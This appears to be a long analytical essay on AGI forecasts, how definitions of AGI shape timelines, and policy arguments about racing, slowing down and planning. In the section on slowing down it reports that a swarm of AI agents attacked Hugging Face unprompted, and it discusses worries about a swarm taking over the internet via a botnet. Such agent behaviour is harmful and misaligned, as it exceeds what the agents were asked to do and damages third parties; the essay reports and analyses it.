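| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters' median: 2035 | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold | Subject experts' median: 2030 | July 2025 |
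| AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI Impacts' 2023 survey: 2050 | OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |
| Another Millennium Prize Problem falls by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: 10% | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Tao's speculation: 2050 | November 2026 |

The forecasts in the table all erred in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. One surprise wouldn't discredit a forecaster, because even a well-calibrated one will see some unlikely events happen. The five errors are not independent evidence, however, since a person who expected slow progress on the Olympiad would expect slow progress on the Riemann hypothesis too.

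Subtracting the same number of years from every AI forecast would be a mistake, because some forecasts have predicted progress too early. GPT-5, for example, fell short of the schedule in *AI 2027*. People remember the forecasts that a famous result overturned, but they seldom collect failed predictions of rapid progress.

The wording of forecasting questions also matters. Before Alpöge turned to the Riemann hypothesis, he and Tristan Buckmaster worked on Navier–Stokes with a method called forcing. According to Scientific American, the method exploits a term in the Clay Institute's version of the equations that most experts leave out. A solution that depends on this term could meet a forecasting question's written conditions without settling the version that many mathematicians had in mind.

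### From mathematics to general ability

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, thinks the Riemann proof shows that AI no longer lacks intelligence. In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he argues that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", so AI should soon be able to do it. The remaining needs, in his view, are mostly technical setup, context and know-how.

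The argument holds only if work that is easier for people is also easier for AI, and AI's jagged abilities make that unreliable. Mathematics is also easier to check than most work. A proof checker can show within minutes whether an AI's argument is valid, so the AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. A researcher choosing which experiment to run has no such checker. The missing context and know-how may therefore be the harder part. They resemble the weaknesses Dwarkesh Patel described when he argued that AI doesn't learn on the job.

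Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, gives another reason to take the proof seriously, writing that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A sign chosen in advance is better evidence than one picked afterwards, because nobody could have selected it for its result. But in the best-known example, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so. The story doesn't use the hypothesis as a measure of ability. The real proof took far less computing power, so the problem may require less intelligence than the story suggested.

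According to Understanding AI, superintelligence may be close, or AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding.

### Shane Legg's revision

In mid-September, after the release of Astra, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he moved his forecast earlier, and Inc. Russia gives the new probability as 65%.

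Odds show how much evidence this change implies. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, while 65% means odds of 65 to 35, or about 1.9 to 1. Bayes' rule says:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI is near ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Legg's revision therefore implies that what he learned between September and November was about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI will arrive by 2028 as if it won't, which is moderate evidence. If it had been ten times as likely, he would have moved from 50% to 91%.

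The ratio of 1.9 assumes that both forecasts have the same deadline. Inc. Russia's wording can also mean "before 2028", a year earlier than the end of 2028. If Legg had previously given only a 40% chance for that earlier deadline, for example, a move to 65% would imply a ratio of 2.8. The mathematics results may not explain the whole change either, since Legg also sees unreleased work at Google DeepMind.

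Other people can accept his reading of the evidence without adopting his date. Suppose Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters with medians of 2040, apply the ratio of 1.9 to their chances of AGI by 2030. Ben's rises from 25% to 38%, and Ana's from 1% to 1.8%, so she still thinks AGI by 2030 is very unlikely. Someone who had expected the Riemann proof in 2026 would have little reason to change their forecast.

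A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also far from the everyday mental tasks by which Legg defines minimal AGI, and closer to the exceptional achievements he reserves for full AGI. To pass his proposed test, as The Decoder describes it, an AI must first complete a broad set of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system must then search for months without finding a weakness. AI may therefore produce some of the feats of full AGI before it has all the abilities of minimal AGI.

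In April, his co-founder Demis Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems he considers essential for AGI, according to Tom's Guide. The November proofs are evidence about reasoning, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI can remember what it has learned.

### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by roughly eight points a year before April 2024 and roughly 15 points a year afterward. The faster pace continued for well over a year, so this was a lasting increase in the rate of progress rather than a one-time jump.

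If the change lasts, it cuts the wait for any given score almost in half. A score 30 points above today's best would take two years at the new rate and nearly four at the old one. Even if the old rate had returned in September 2026, the faster period would have brought every later milestone forward by about two years. Nobody knows what score on the index corresponds to AGI, so these figures give the time saved but no arrival date.

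A trend line fitted to models released since 2024 already includes the faster pace. A forecaster who starts from METR's 89-day doubling time and then moves her date earlier because of Epoch AI's finding would therefore be counting much the same acceleration twice.

The index is also the best evidence against reading too much into the benchmark leaps of 2026. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of the trend is 14 points a year. At that rate, the best model would have scored 165 in September 2026, so Astra was less than two months ahead of the trend, even though its scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 had looked like enormous leaps.

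AI improves at different things at different times, so a breakthrough in mathematics can coincide with slow progress elsewhere, and a combined index will then show ordinary growth. The index may miss some changes because it depends on the tests people have built, and its September value predates the Riemann proof. But a forecaster who thinks general ability leapt in 2026 has to explain why the index rose at close to its usual rate.

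### AI that does AI research

A loop could move the date much further, so it matters how much of AI research AI already does.

Both leading American companies report that AI's share of their research and development is growing rapidly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

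The share of research that AI does doesn't directly show how much faster research is going. If the 26% measures research by the time it used to take, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from this part alone to 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, even if Claude did its share instantly. AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the total effect may already be larger, and METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic suggests that it is.

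That estimate does not establish a loop. If AI makes research 1.9 times as fast and the pace then stays there, progress is faster but does not keep accelerating. In a loop, the speed-up has to keep growing, for example from two times to three to five. METR's figure is a single, uncertain average for one company. There is no clear evidence yet that the pace has doubled and stayed doubled, let alone kept rising. Epoch AI's industry-wide index grew in 2026 at nearly the same rate as before.

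*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found that AI's time horizon on real work at OpenAI has grown slowly, which also counts against a strong feedback loop so far. The analysis hardly covers Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data, so research could be accelerating more at one company than at the other.

The lack of a visible loop in 2026 is weaker evidence about 2028. Anthropic's share rose 25 points in six months, and under Amdahl's law most of the speed-up comes late, as AI takes over the last parts of the work. A forecaster who waited for clear acceleration before allowing for a loop would change her forecast only after much of the time had gone.

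Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference in December that progress had sped up sharply during 2026 and would do so again in 2027, according to Business Standard (2026). He gave no measurement, but if he is right about AI as a whole, Epoch AI's index should rise by clearly more than 15 points in 2027.

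## Strategic arguments that depend on when AGI arrives

Many arguments about AI policy have the same form: AGI will arrive by year T, AGI will have consequence C, and therefore a government or company should do X now. Often the first premise relies on an easy definition of AGI, which makes the date early, and the second on a demanding one, which makes the consequence large. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because the two premises are about different kinds of AI.

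Suppose a minister is deciding whether to spend $30 billion on defences against cyberattacks enabled by AGI. She reads a forecast that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and a study estimating that it would enable attacks costing her country $100 billion, which the defences would prevent. The forecaster means AI that can do ordinary desk work, but the study is about AI that outperforms every human expert, which the forecaster gives only a 20% chance by 2030. Using the study's definition throughout, the defences would prevent an expected loss of $20 billion, which is less than they cost. If she combined the 60% with the $100 billion, the expected loss would come to $60 billion and the defences would seem worth buying.

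The minister may still be right to buy them, since a 20% chance would be enough to justify the purchase if the attacks could cost $500 billion. She could also add a premise that links the two definitions, such as that AI able to do desk work will lead within two years to AI that outclasses every expert. Her critics would then know which claim to dispute.

### Racing to AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The Commission is well respected in Washington, and its proposal caused a stir among AI policy researchers, according to Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*.

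The Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). This definition is close to Superhuman, the top level in *Levels of AGI*, and well above the level that corresponds to OpenAI's Charter. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put even HLMI, which only has to beat ordinary workers, at 2042.

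The recommendation gives no date, but a crash programme makes most sense if the goal is near. Some forecasters expect AI this powerful by the early 2030s. But most of the earliest published dates are for easier milestones, such as Legg's minimal AGI or the automated coder, so anyone who cites them to support the Commission's programme has changed the definition.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also fails on how success would be tested. Its scientists could tell whether the first atomic bomb worked by exploding it, but to confirm that a system met the Commission's definition, the government would have to compare it with the best person in every field.

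A defender of the programme could reply that power stations and chip factories take years to build, so Congress can't wait until the date is certain. This is a good reason to start on the slowest investments early. Many of them would also pay off with AI that falls far short of the Commission's definition of AGI, so those can be justified without assuming that AGI will arrive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed case for racing in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" (quoted in Rose-Hulman's course slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1*, 2024). Readers have understood his "AGI" differently. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes it as a system that could replace a remote machine-learning researcher or engineer. Kannegieter (2024), who thinks Aschenbrenner's assumptions about AGI's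 imminence need more scrutiny, describes it as AI that can automate complex knowledge work in general. An AI that was excellent at machine learning but poor at law would meet only the first description.

Aschenbrenner's military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, is about superintelligence. He expects automated AI researchers to produce it quickly, which links AGI to superintelligence, a step many other arguments leave out. But he also writes that being "months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", as if the advantage came with AGI itself. If AGI has the same definition throughout, this claim depends heavily on AGI leading quickly to superintelligence.

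| What "AGI" means | Is it plausible by 2027? | Does it give a decisive military advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace a remote AI researcher | Yes, on his forecast | Only if it soon leads to superintelligence |
| Superintelligence | Only if AI research then speeds up enormously | Yes, on his argument |

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the military advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

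A two-year lead is worth 20 years of military progress only if military research goes ten times as fast as usual. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work, or exactly 90% if it did that share instantly. Building factories and testing weapons could easily take up more than the remaining 10%. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that such frictions could slow progress, but he expects robots to remove many of them.

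The size of the lead matters just as much. Amodei says American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. At ten times the usual pace, that lead would be worth 5 to 10 years of military progress, much less than the coalition had. Aschenbrenner argues, however, that in a very rapid intelligence explosion, even a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and that superhuman hacking might then disable an enemy's forces. The argument therefore depends mainly on how fast AI improves after AGI, which is hard to infer from the date AGI arrives.

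His case for better security depends much less on definitions, because a model can be worth protecting long before it counts as AGI. He warns that China could steal an American company's algorithms or a finished model, in which case racing faster would not preserve a lead.

The best defence of racing is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could delay for six months at a dangerous moment if it had a two-year lead, but not if its lead were only two months. This works only if the leader does slow down then, and if its earlier racing doesn't make China speed up too.

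### Who gains from a race

RAND has published a mathematical model in which a country weighs the expected advantage of reaching AGI first against the risks, then decides whether to speed up. A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how changing the definition of AGI can affect that decision.

Two countries each choose whether to race. If only one races, it gains B and the other loses B. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each country that races also creates a risk, such as losing control of AI, that harms each country by D. If B is greater than D, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

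| Which AI the estimates describe | Advantage of being first (B) | Cost of the added risk (D) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI for both | 2 | 3 | Hold back |
| Superintelligence for both | 10 | 15 | Hold back |
| Superintelligence for the advantage, today's AI for the risk | 10 | 3 | Race |

With these numbers, holding back is better under either definition, and racing looks better only to someone who compares the advantage under one definition with the risk under the other. The same mistake can also wrongly favor holding back. If superintelligence brought an advantage of 20, racing would be better, but an official who compared today's advantage of 2 with superintelligence's risk of 15 would choose to hold back.

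When both countries accept the third row's numbers, both race and each loses 6, whereas neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider an all-out race dangerous for the United States. To reduce the pressure to race, they recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the simple model, resilience lowers B, because a country that can withstand its rival's lead loses less by coming second.

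### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but doesn't give a date for AGI. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster because it increasingly helps to build its successors. It also alarmed him when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

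He worries that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The date and the damage are both predictions about the same imagined swarm, so the definition doesn't change in this part of the argument. The weak point is the assumption that AI will become more capable without becoming better behaved. The incident shows that the faults exist, but not that they will persist as companies respond to them. Amodei also presents the 6 to 12 months as a worry and doesn't support it with a calculation.

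Amodei thinks "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't say which levels are critical, and the value of the delay depends on how far away they are. An extra year doubles the time for safety research if AI would otherwise reach them in one year, but adds only 10% if they are ten years away. The delay may also postpone benefits, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

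The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks a delay is useful only once researchers can learn from the models and before the models become too dangerous.

His case for restricting China's access to chips depends more heavily on a date. In an essay from January 2026, he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates. He wrote that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that someone will very likely build this "country" during those years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Suppose China catches up in chips in 2031. If the "country of geniuses" arrives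 in 2029, the restrictions could decide who builds it first. If it arrives in 2036, China will have had plentiful chips for five years. We can't tell which date is more likely from a forecast for a kind of AGI that is easier to build.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The first three make sense no matter when AGI arrives, because models already cause incidents. The speed limits are much more useful if AI is close to automating AI research.

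Even measures that don't depend on a date may be hard to carry out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports risk assessments but thinks companies could easily manipulate them. He adds that outside evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be safe or how he would notice if he were wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

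Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as "AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban avoids having to predict a date, but regulators would still need a definition of superintelligent AI, preferably one that lets them recognise such a system before anyone has built it.

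Amodei's best reply to someone who doubts his dates is that slowing down is a precaution with little downside. He expects progress to "still seem fast", so a mistaken slowdown would lose some time, whereas a company can't go back and do the safety research after a disaster. This argument is persuasive for a modest slowdown, but it depends more on the danger being near as the delay gets longer and the sacrifice greater.

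Governments have mostly responded to Amodei's proposed slowdown by treating AI as a race. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Neither response specifies what a country would have to build to win. Amodei shares some of the concern about losing and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

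### Treating AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers shouldn't plan around AGI at all. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted them as calling it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone on the way to transformative AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects, so businesses and governments have no reason to do anything differently if a company declares that it has built AGI.

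Their economic argument is that AI affects the economy only as organisations adopt it, which takes decades. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan tells Ajeya Cotra that he expects AI to learn how to handle unusual cases, but thinks it will often have to learn this by doing real work inside organisations, which limits how fast they can adopt it. Cotra asks whether AI could instead learn in areas where data is easy to collect and apply the skills elsewhere. If it can, a company might need to do much less training of its own before using AI for a new job.

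The strength of their conclusion depends on the definition of AGI.

| What "AGI" means | Is it safe to expect gradual effects? |
|---|---|
| AI that matches typical professionals at many desk tasks | Mostly, since companies still have to reorganise their work |
| AI that can do all AI research | Much less so, since an AI company could adopt it immediately |
| Superintelligence with robots and factories | Not from past experience alone, since it might carry out much of the adoption itself |

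The events of 2026 give some support to their claim about the first kind. Neither AI's success on GDPval nor the September claims that AGI had arrived marked a sudden change in the economy. One exception to their claim was OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, which attached legal consequences to a declaration of AGI.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into an argument about slow adoption, because the agents could do damage without businesses reorganising first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the agents weren't AGI either, so a government that had waited for AGI before regulating would have missed the danger. This is the most useful part of their argument, and it holds under every definition of AGI. But it doesn't show that effects will always be gradual, since AI could start to speed up its own development.

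### RAND's exercises with two "moonshots"

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a simulated crisis in which people had to make such decisions. RAND ran the exercise six times. Participants advised the American president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

In the first part, intelligence agencies reported that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for support.

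Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

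Definitions can cause confusion in this scenario because the Chinese programme and the American company may have different goals. An adviser who accepts the company's threshold may think the United States has already won, while a colleague who reserves the word AGI for a much more powerful system may think both sides are years away. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

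The six runs belong to a larger programme. Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, taking more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. This implies about 13 people per session, so the six runs probably involved around 80 people.

That shows that definitions and recommendations were correlated, but not that the definitions caused the recommendations, because participants brought their own definitions. Someone who already feared China may have naturally thought of AGI as a decisive weapon. RAND could test whether definitions affect recommendations by assigning definitions at random, as AI Impacts did with its questions about tasks and occupations.

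### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Some commitments take effect only when AGI is near. In its Charter, OpenAI worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. It therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

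Whether this trigger condition has already been met depends on the definition of AGI. Shane Legg's 65% chance of AGI by 2028 is above the required probability, and the date roughly fits a two-year window from December 2026. But he is forecasting minimal AGI, which is much easier to reach than the Charter's AGI. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

The Charter also refers to a particular project's chance of success. Suppose there is a 65% chance that someone will build AGI within two years. If OpenAI counts only the first project to build it as a success, the leading rival would need a 77% chance of being first, because 0.65 × 0.77 = 0.50. If coming second also counts, several rivals could meet the condition at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to help.

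A promise that takes effect only after a confident short-term forecast can take effect too late or not at all, because forecasters may remain uncertain until AGI arrives. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, as long as it hasn't yet arrived, will always put the probability for the next two years at 19% (1 − 0.9²), even in the month before AGI appears. She would need a yearly chance of about 29% to reach 50%.

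The Charter doesn't say who should estimate the probability or decide whether a rival is safety-conscious. If OpenAI does both, it has to judge whether to give up its own business. This matters in practice because Anthropic is now winning the AI race, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators. Outside evaluation would put rivals under similar scrutiny, but that is much less than helping one of them reach AGI first.

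A promise could have a clearer trigger. For example, OpenAI might agree to join a rival's project once an independent evaluator found that the rival's AI could do a stated share of AI research without people. OpenAI would still have to decide what share justified joining, but it could do so before it knew which company would benefit.

### Two names for the same talks

Governments face similar problems when they negotiate. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The American government calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

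The American name suggests talks about systems far beyond human ability, while the Chinese name also covers AI already in use. Diplomats can work with two names. The difference would matter more if the countries agreed to limit "superintelligence", because each could claim that its own most powerful system didn't qualify.

The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. An official who learns that an AI has broken into a power company's computers could report it without deciding whether the AI is superintelligent. The governments would still have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, but they could do that with examples.

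### Do vague dates serve funding and lobbying?

Some critics think AGI remains poorly defined because the vagueness is useful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that venture capital thrives on promises that nobody can check. Ordinary hype leads to disappointment when a product fails to appear, but "deep hype" lasts longer because it promises to transform civilisation at an uncertain future date. A company that fails to deliver AGI can change what it means by the word and keep raising money, whereas one that failed to deliver a better insulin would struggle to recover.

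He also thinks such promises weaken democratic oversight, because investors and founders who present themselves as protecting humanity's distant future can make ordinary regulation look outdated or irresponsible. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the original posting of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that part of AI companies' market value may rest on the promise of AGI, and that being seen as a leader helps a company attract customers and staff.

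People on several sides of the debate have financial interests in it. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays. The essays also predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and that it was citing a potential market of $30 trillion. That is ten times the combined yearly pay in the 44 American occupations that GDPval covers, so the figure makes sense only if AI eventually does a very large amount of work.

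Anthropic also lobbies. A draft federal AI safety law that it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in September. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi criticises the draft for overriding too much state law. The company's head of federal affairs said Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to be included. The leak is evidence that Anthropic tries to shape the law, but not that it uses AGI dates to do so.

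None of this shows that the forecasts are insincere. Someone who honestly expects AGI by 2027 has good reason to start an AGI fund. Karpf objects to letting companies regulate themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Belsunces Gonçalves' paper is theoretical and draws on selected statements by AI leaders, so it can show how vague promises might attract money but not how much they have attracted.

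His theory also fits some forecasts better than others. Amodei's warning about a botnet has a 2027 deadline and Legg's forecast has a 2028 one, but promoters who wanted to avoid being proved wrong would do better to choose later dates. Legg's forecast will still be hard to score if people can't agree whether minimal AGI has arrived, while Amodei has described the botnet specifically enough for people to recognise it.

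Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is some evidence that its warnings are sincere, because the delay could cost it money. A sceptic could reply that a reputation for caution is also valuable to a company selling shares. Company records would be a better test. If executives gave the public earlier dates than they used in their own budgets, or changed their definition of AGI shortly before asking investors for money, the charge of hype would be much stronger.

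## Planning without a single date

Governments have to plan for AGI without knowing when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of asking for a date. They want planners to use forecasts to build scenarios, to separate policies that depend on timing from those that don't, and to choose in advance which events will make them reconsider their plans.

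### Scenarios instead of a best guess

Military planners prepare for plausible events that would do great damage, such as a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they consider them unlikely. An official planning for AI might similarly write one scenario in which AI automates AI research by 2029 and another in which progress stalls until the 2040s, then check which policies help in both.

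Some policies make sense whenever AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list government experts who can evaluate AI models, systems for tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. Others depend on the date. Imposing strict safety rules at once makes sense only if AGI is near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues therefore match each area of policy to its own kind of evidence.

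| Area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous ability, even before its release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists |
| Research, infrastructure and training of experts | Continuously | These take years to pay off, and stopping and restarting is costly |
| Jobs and retraining | When wages, employment or productivity change | Officials can measure these effects and adjust their response |

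Even in the last row, the government has to prepare some things early. Better unemployment insurance and larger retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so they have to be in place before people lose their jobs.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recommends a similar mix for people who want AI's arrival to go well. Slow projects may achieve nothing if AI transforms the world soon, but they can achieve more than quick ones if it does so late. A group unsure of the date should therefore work on both.

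### When preparing early pays

A common argument for early preparation is that being unprepared costs far more than preparing too soon. Suppose that preparing costs 10 and being caught unprepared costs 100. If p is the chance that AGI arrives before the preparations would otherwise be ready, preparing early pays when:

p × 100 > 10

The break-even point is therefore a 10% chance.

A hypothetical government plans to open a new agency to test AI models at the end of 2035, but it could pay 10 to open the agency sooner. Its advisers are Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters with medians of 2040, and Clara, whose median is 2030.

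| | Median | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI by the end of 2035 | AGI in 2031–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 2030 | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Ben | 2040 | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| Ana | 2040 | 1% | 10% | 9% |

If the agency could open at once, it would save an expected 70 by Clara's forecast and 40 by Ben's. Both would pay the 10, although their medians are ten years apart. Ana has the same median as Ben but would be indifferent, because her expected saving is exactly 10. The decision depends on the chance of an early arrival, which can differ between forecasts with the same median.

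A real agency takes time to build. If it opened at the end of 2030, it would help only if AGI arrived in the following five years, and the last column shows the chance of that. Clara and Ben still put it above 10%, but Ana now puts it below. Clara's case for the agency is only slightly stronger than Ben's, because half of her probability falls before the agency opens. Someone who gave AGI a 95% chance by 2030 would oppose the agency and ask for measures that take only months. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready.

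They also warn that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any precaution. An official who puts the cost of being unprepared at 10,000 lowers the break-even point to 0.1%. The cost of preparing is also easy to underestimate. Premature rules may protect large companies from start-ups, and nobody can count the research that such rules prevent. If the agency's true cost were 25, the break-even point would be 25%, and even Clara would reject an agency that opened in 2030.

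Preparations that are useful whether or not AGI arrives soon avoid much of this dispute. Suppose the agency would save 6 by finding faults in AI that falls well short of AGI. Its net cost would then be 4, the break-even point would be 4%, and Ana would support it too.

### When the date decides

Agreement is harder over a measure that works only once or expires. Suppose a parliament is willing to give the government emergency powers over AI companies once, for about five years, and the powers help only if AGI arrives while they are in force. The same three forecasts give these chances:

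| Period of emergency powers | Clara | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Clara and Ben would use the powers immediately, while Ana would save them for 2036. Starting in 2031 as a compromise would be worse for all three than the period each prefers.

*Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, a forum comment, claims that a two-year shift in a forecaster's median changes their probability of AGI arriving by any given year by only a few percent. This is about right for Ben in the 2030s, when his probability rises two or three points a year, so a two-year shift changes it by four to six points. Ana's probability rises eight points a year in the late 2030s, so the same shift changes it by 16 points. The comment also warns against "plays for variance", risky bets that look good only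 to people who are far too sure of the date. Using the emergency powers in 2036 because of Ana's forecast would be such a bet.

A pause in AI development is the best-known measure whose value depends on timing. Bostrom (2026) models when a pause would be best for people already alive. Under many of his assumptions, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He ties the pause to a stage of development rather than a year, so anyone following his advice would need a way to recognise that stage.

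### Triggers

A trigger is an observable event that planners choose in advance as the signal for a decision. Ana, Ben and Clara could agree to use the emergency powers when a certain event occurs, even though they expect it in different years.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of an event that they think should make planners revise any scenario in which AGI is still far away. One is AI completing software projects that last several weeks without human help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

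These triggers need definitions too. If a multiweek project means at least 80 working hours, it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol met the first trigger in June, since METR's estimates of its time horizon ran from 11.3 to more than 270 hours. The second trigger depends on what "substantially automated" means. Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research is one possible measure, but other companies may count differently. These disputes are narrower than the one over AGI, because people can define a software project without agreeing on what intelligence is.

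Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They take this as evidence that people can't easily specify thresholds in advance or agree on their importance when AI reaches them. The same history also supports firmer commitments, because governments had not agreed beforehand what they would do at any of those milestones. A legislature could take a middle course by promising to vote within 60 days of a trigger but leaving the result open.

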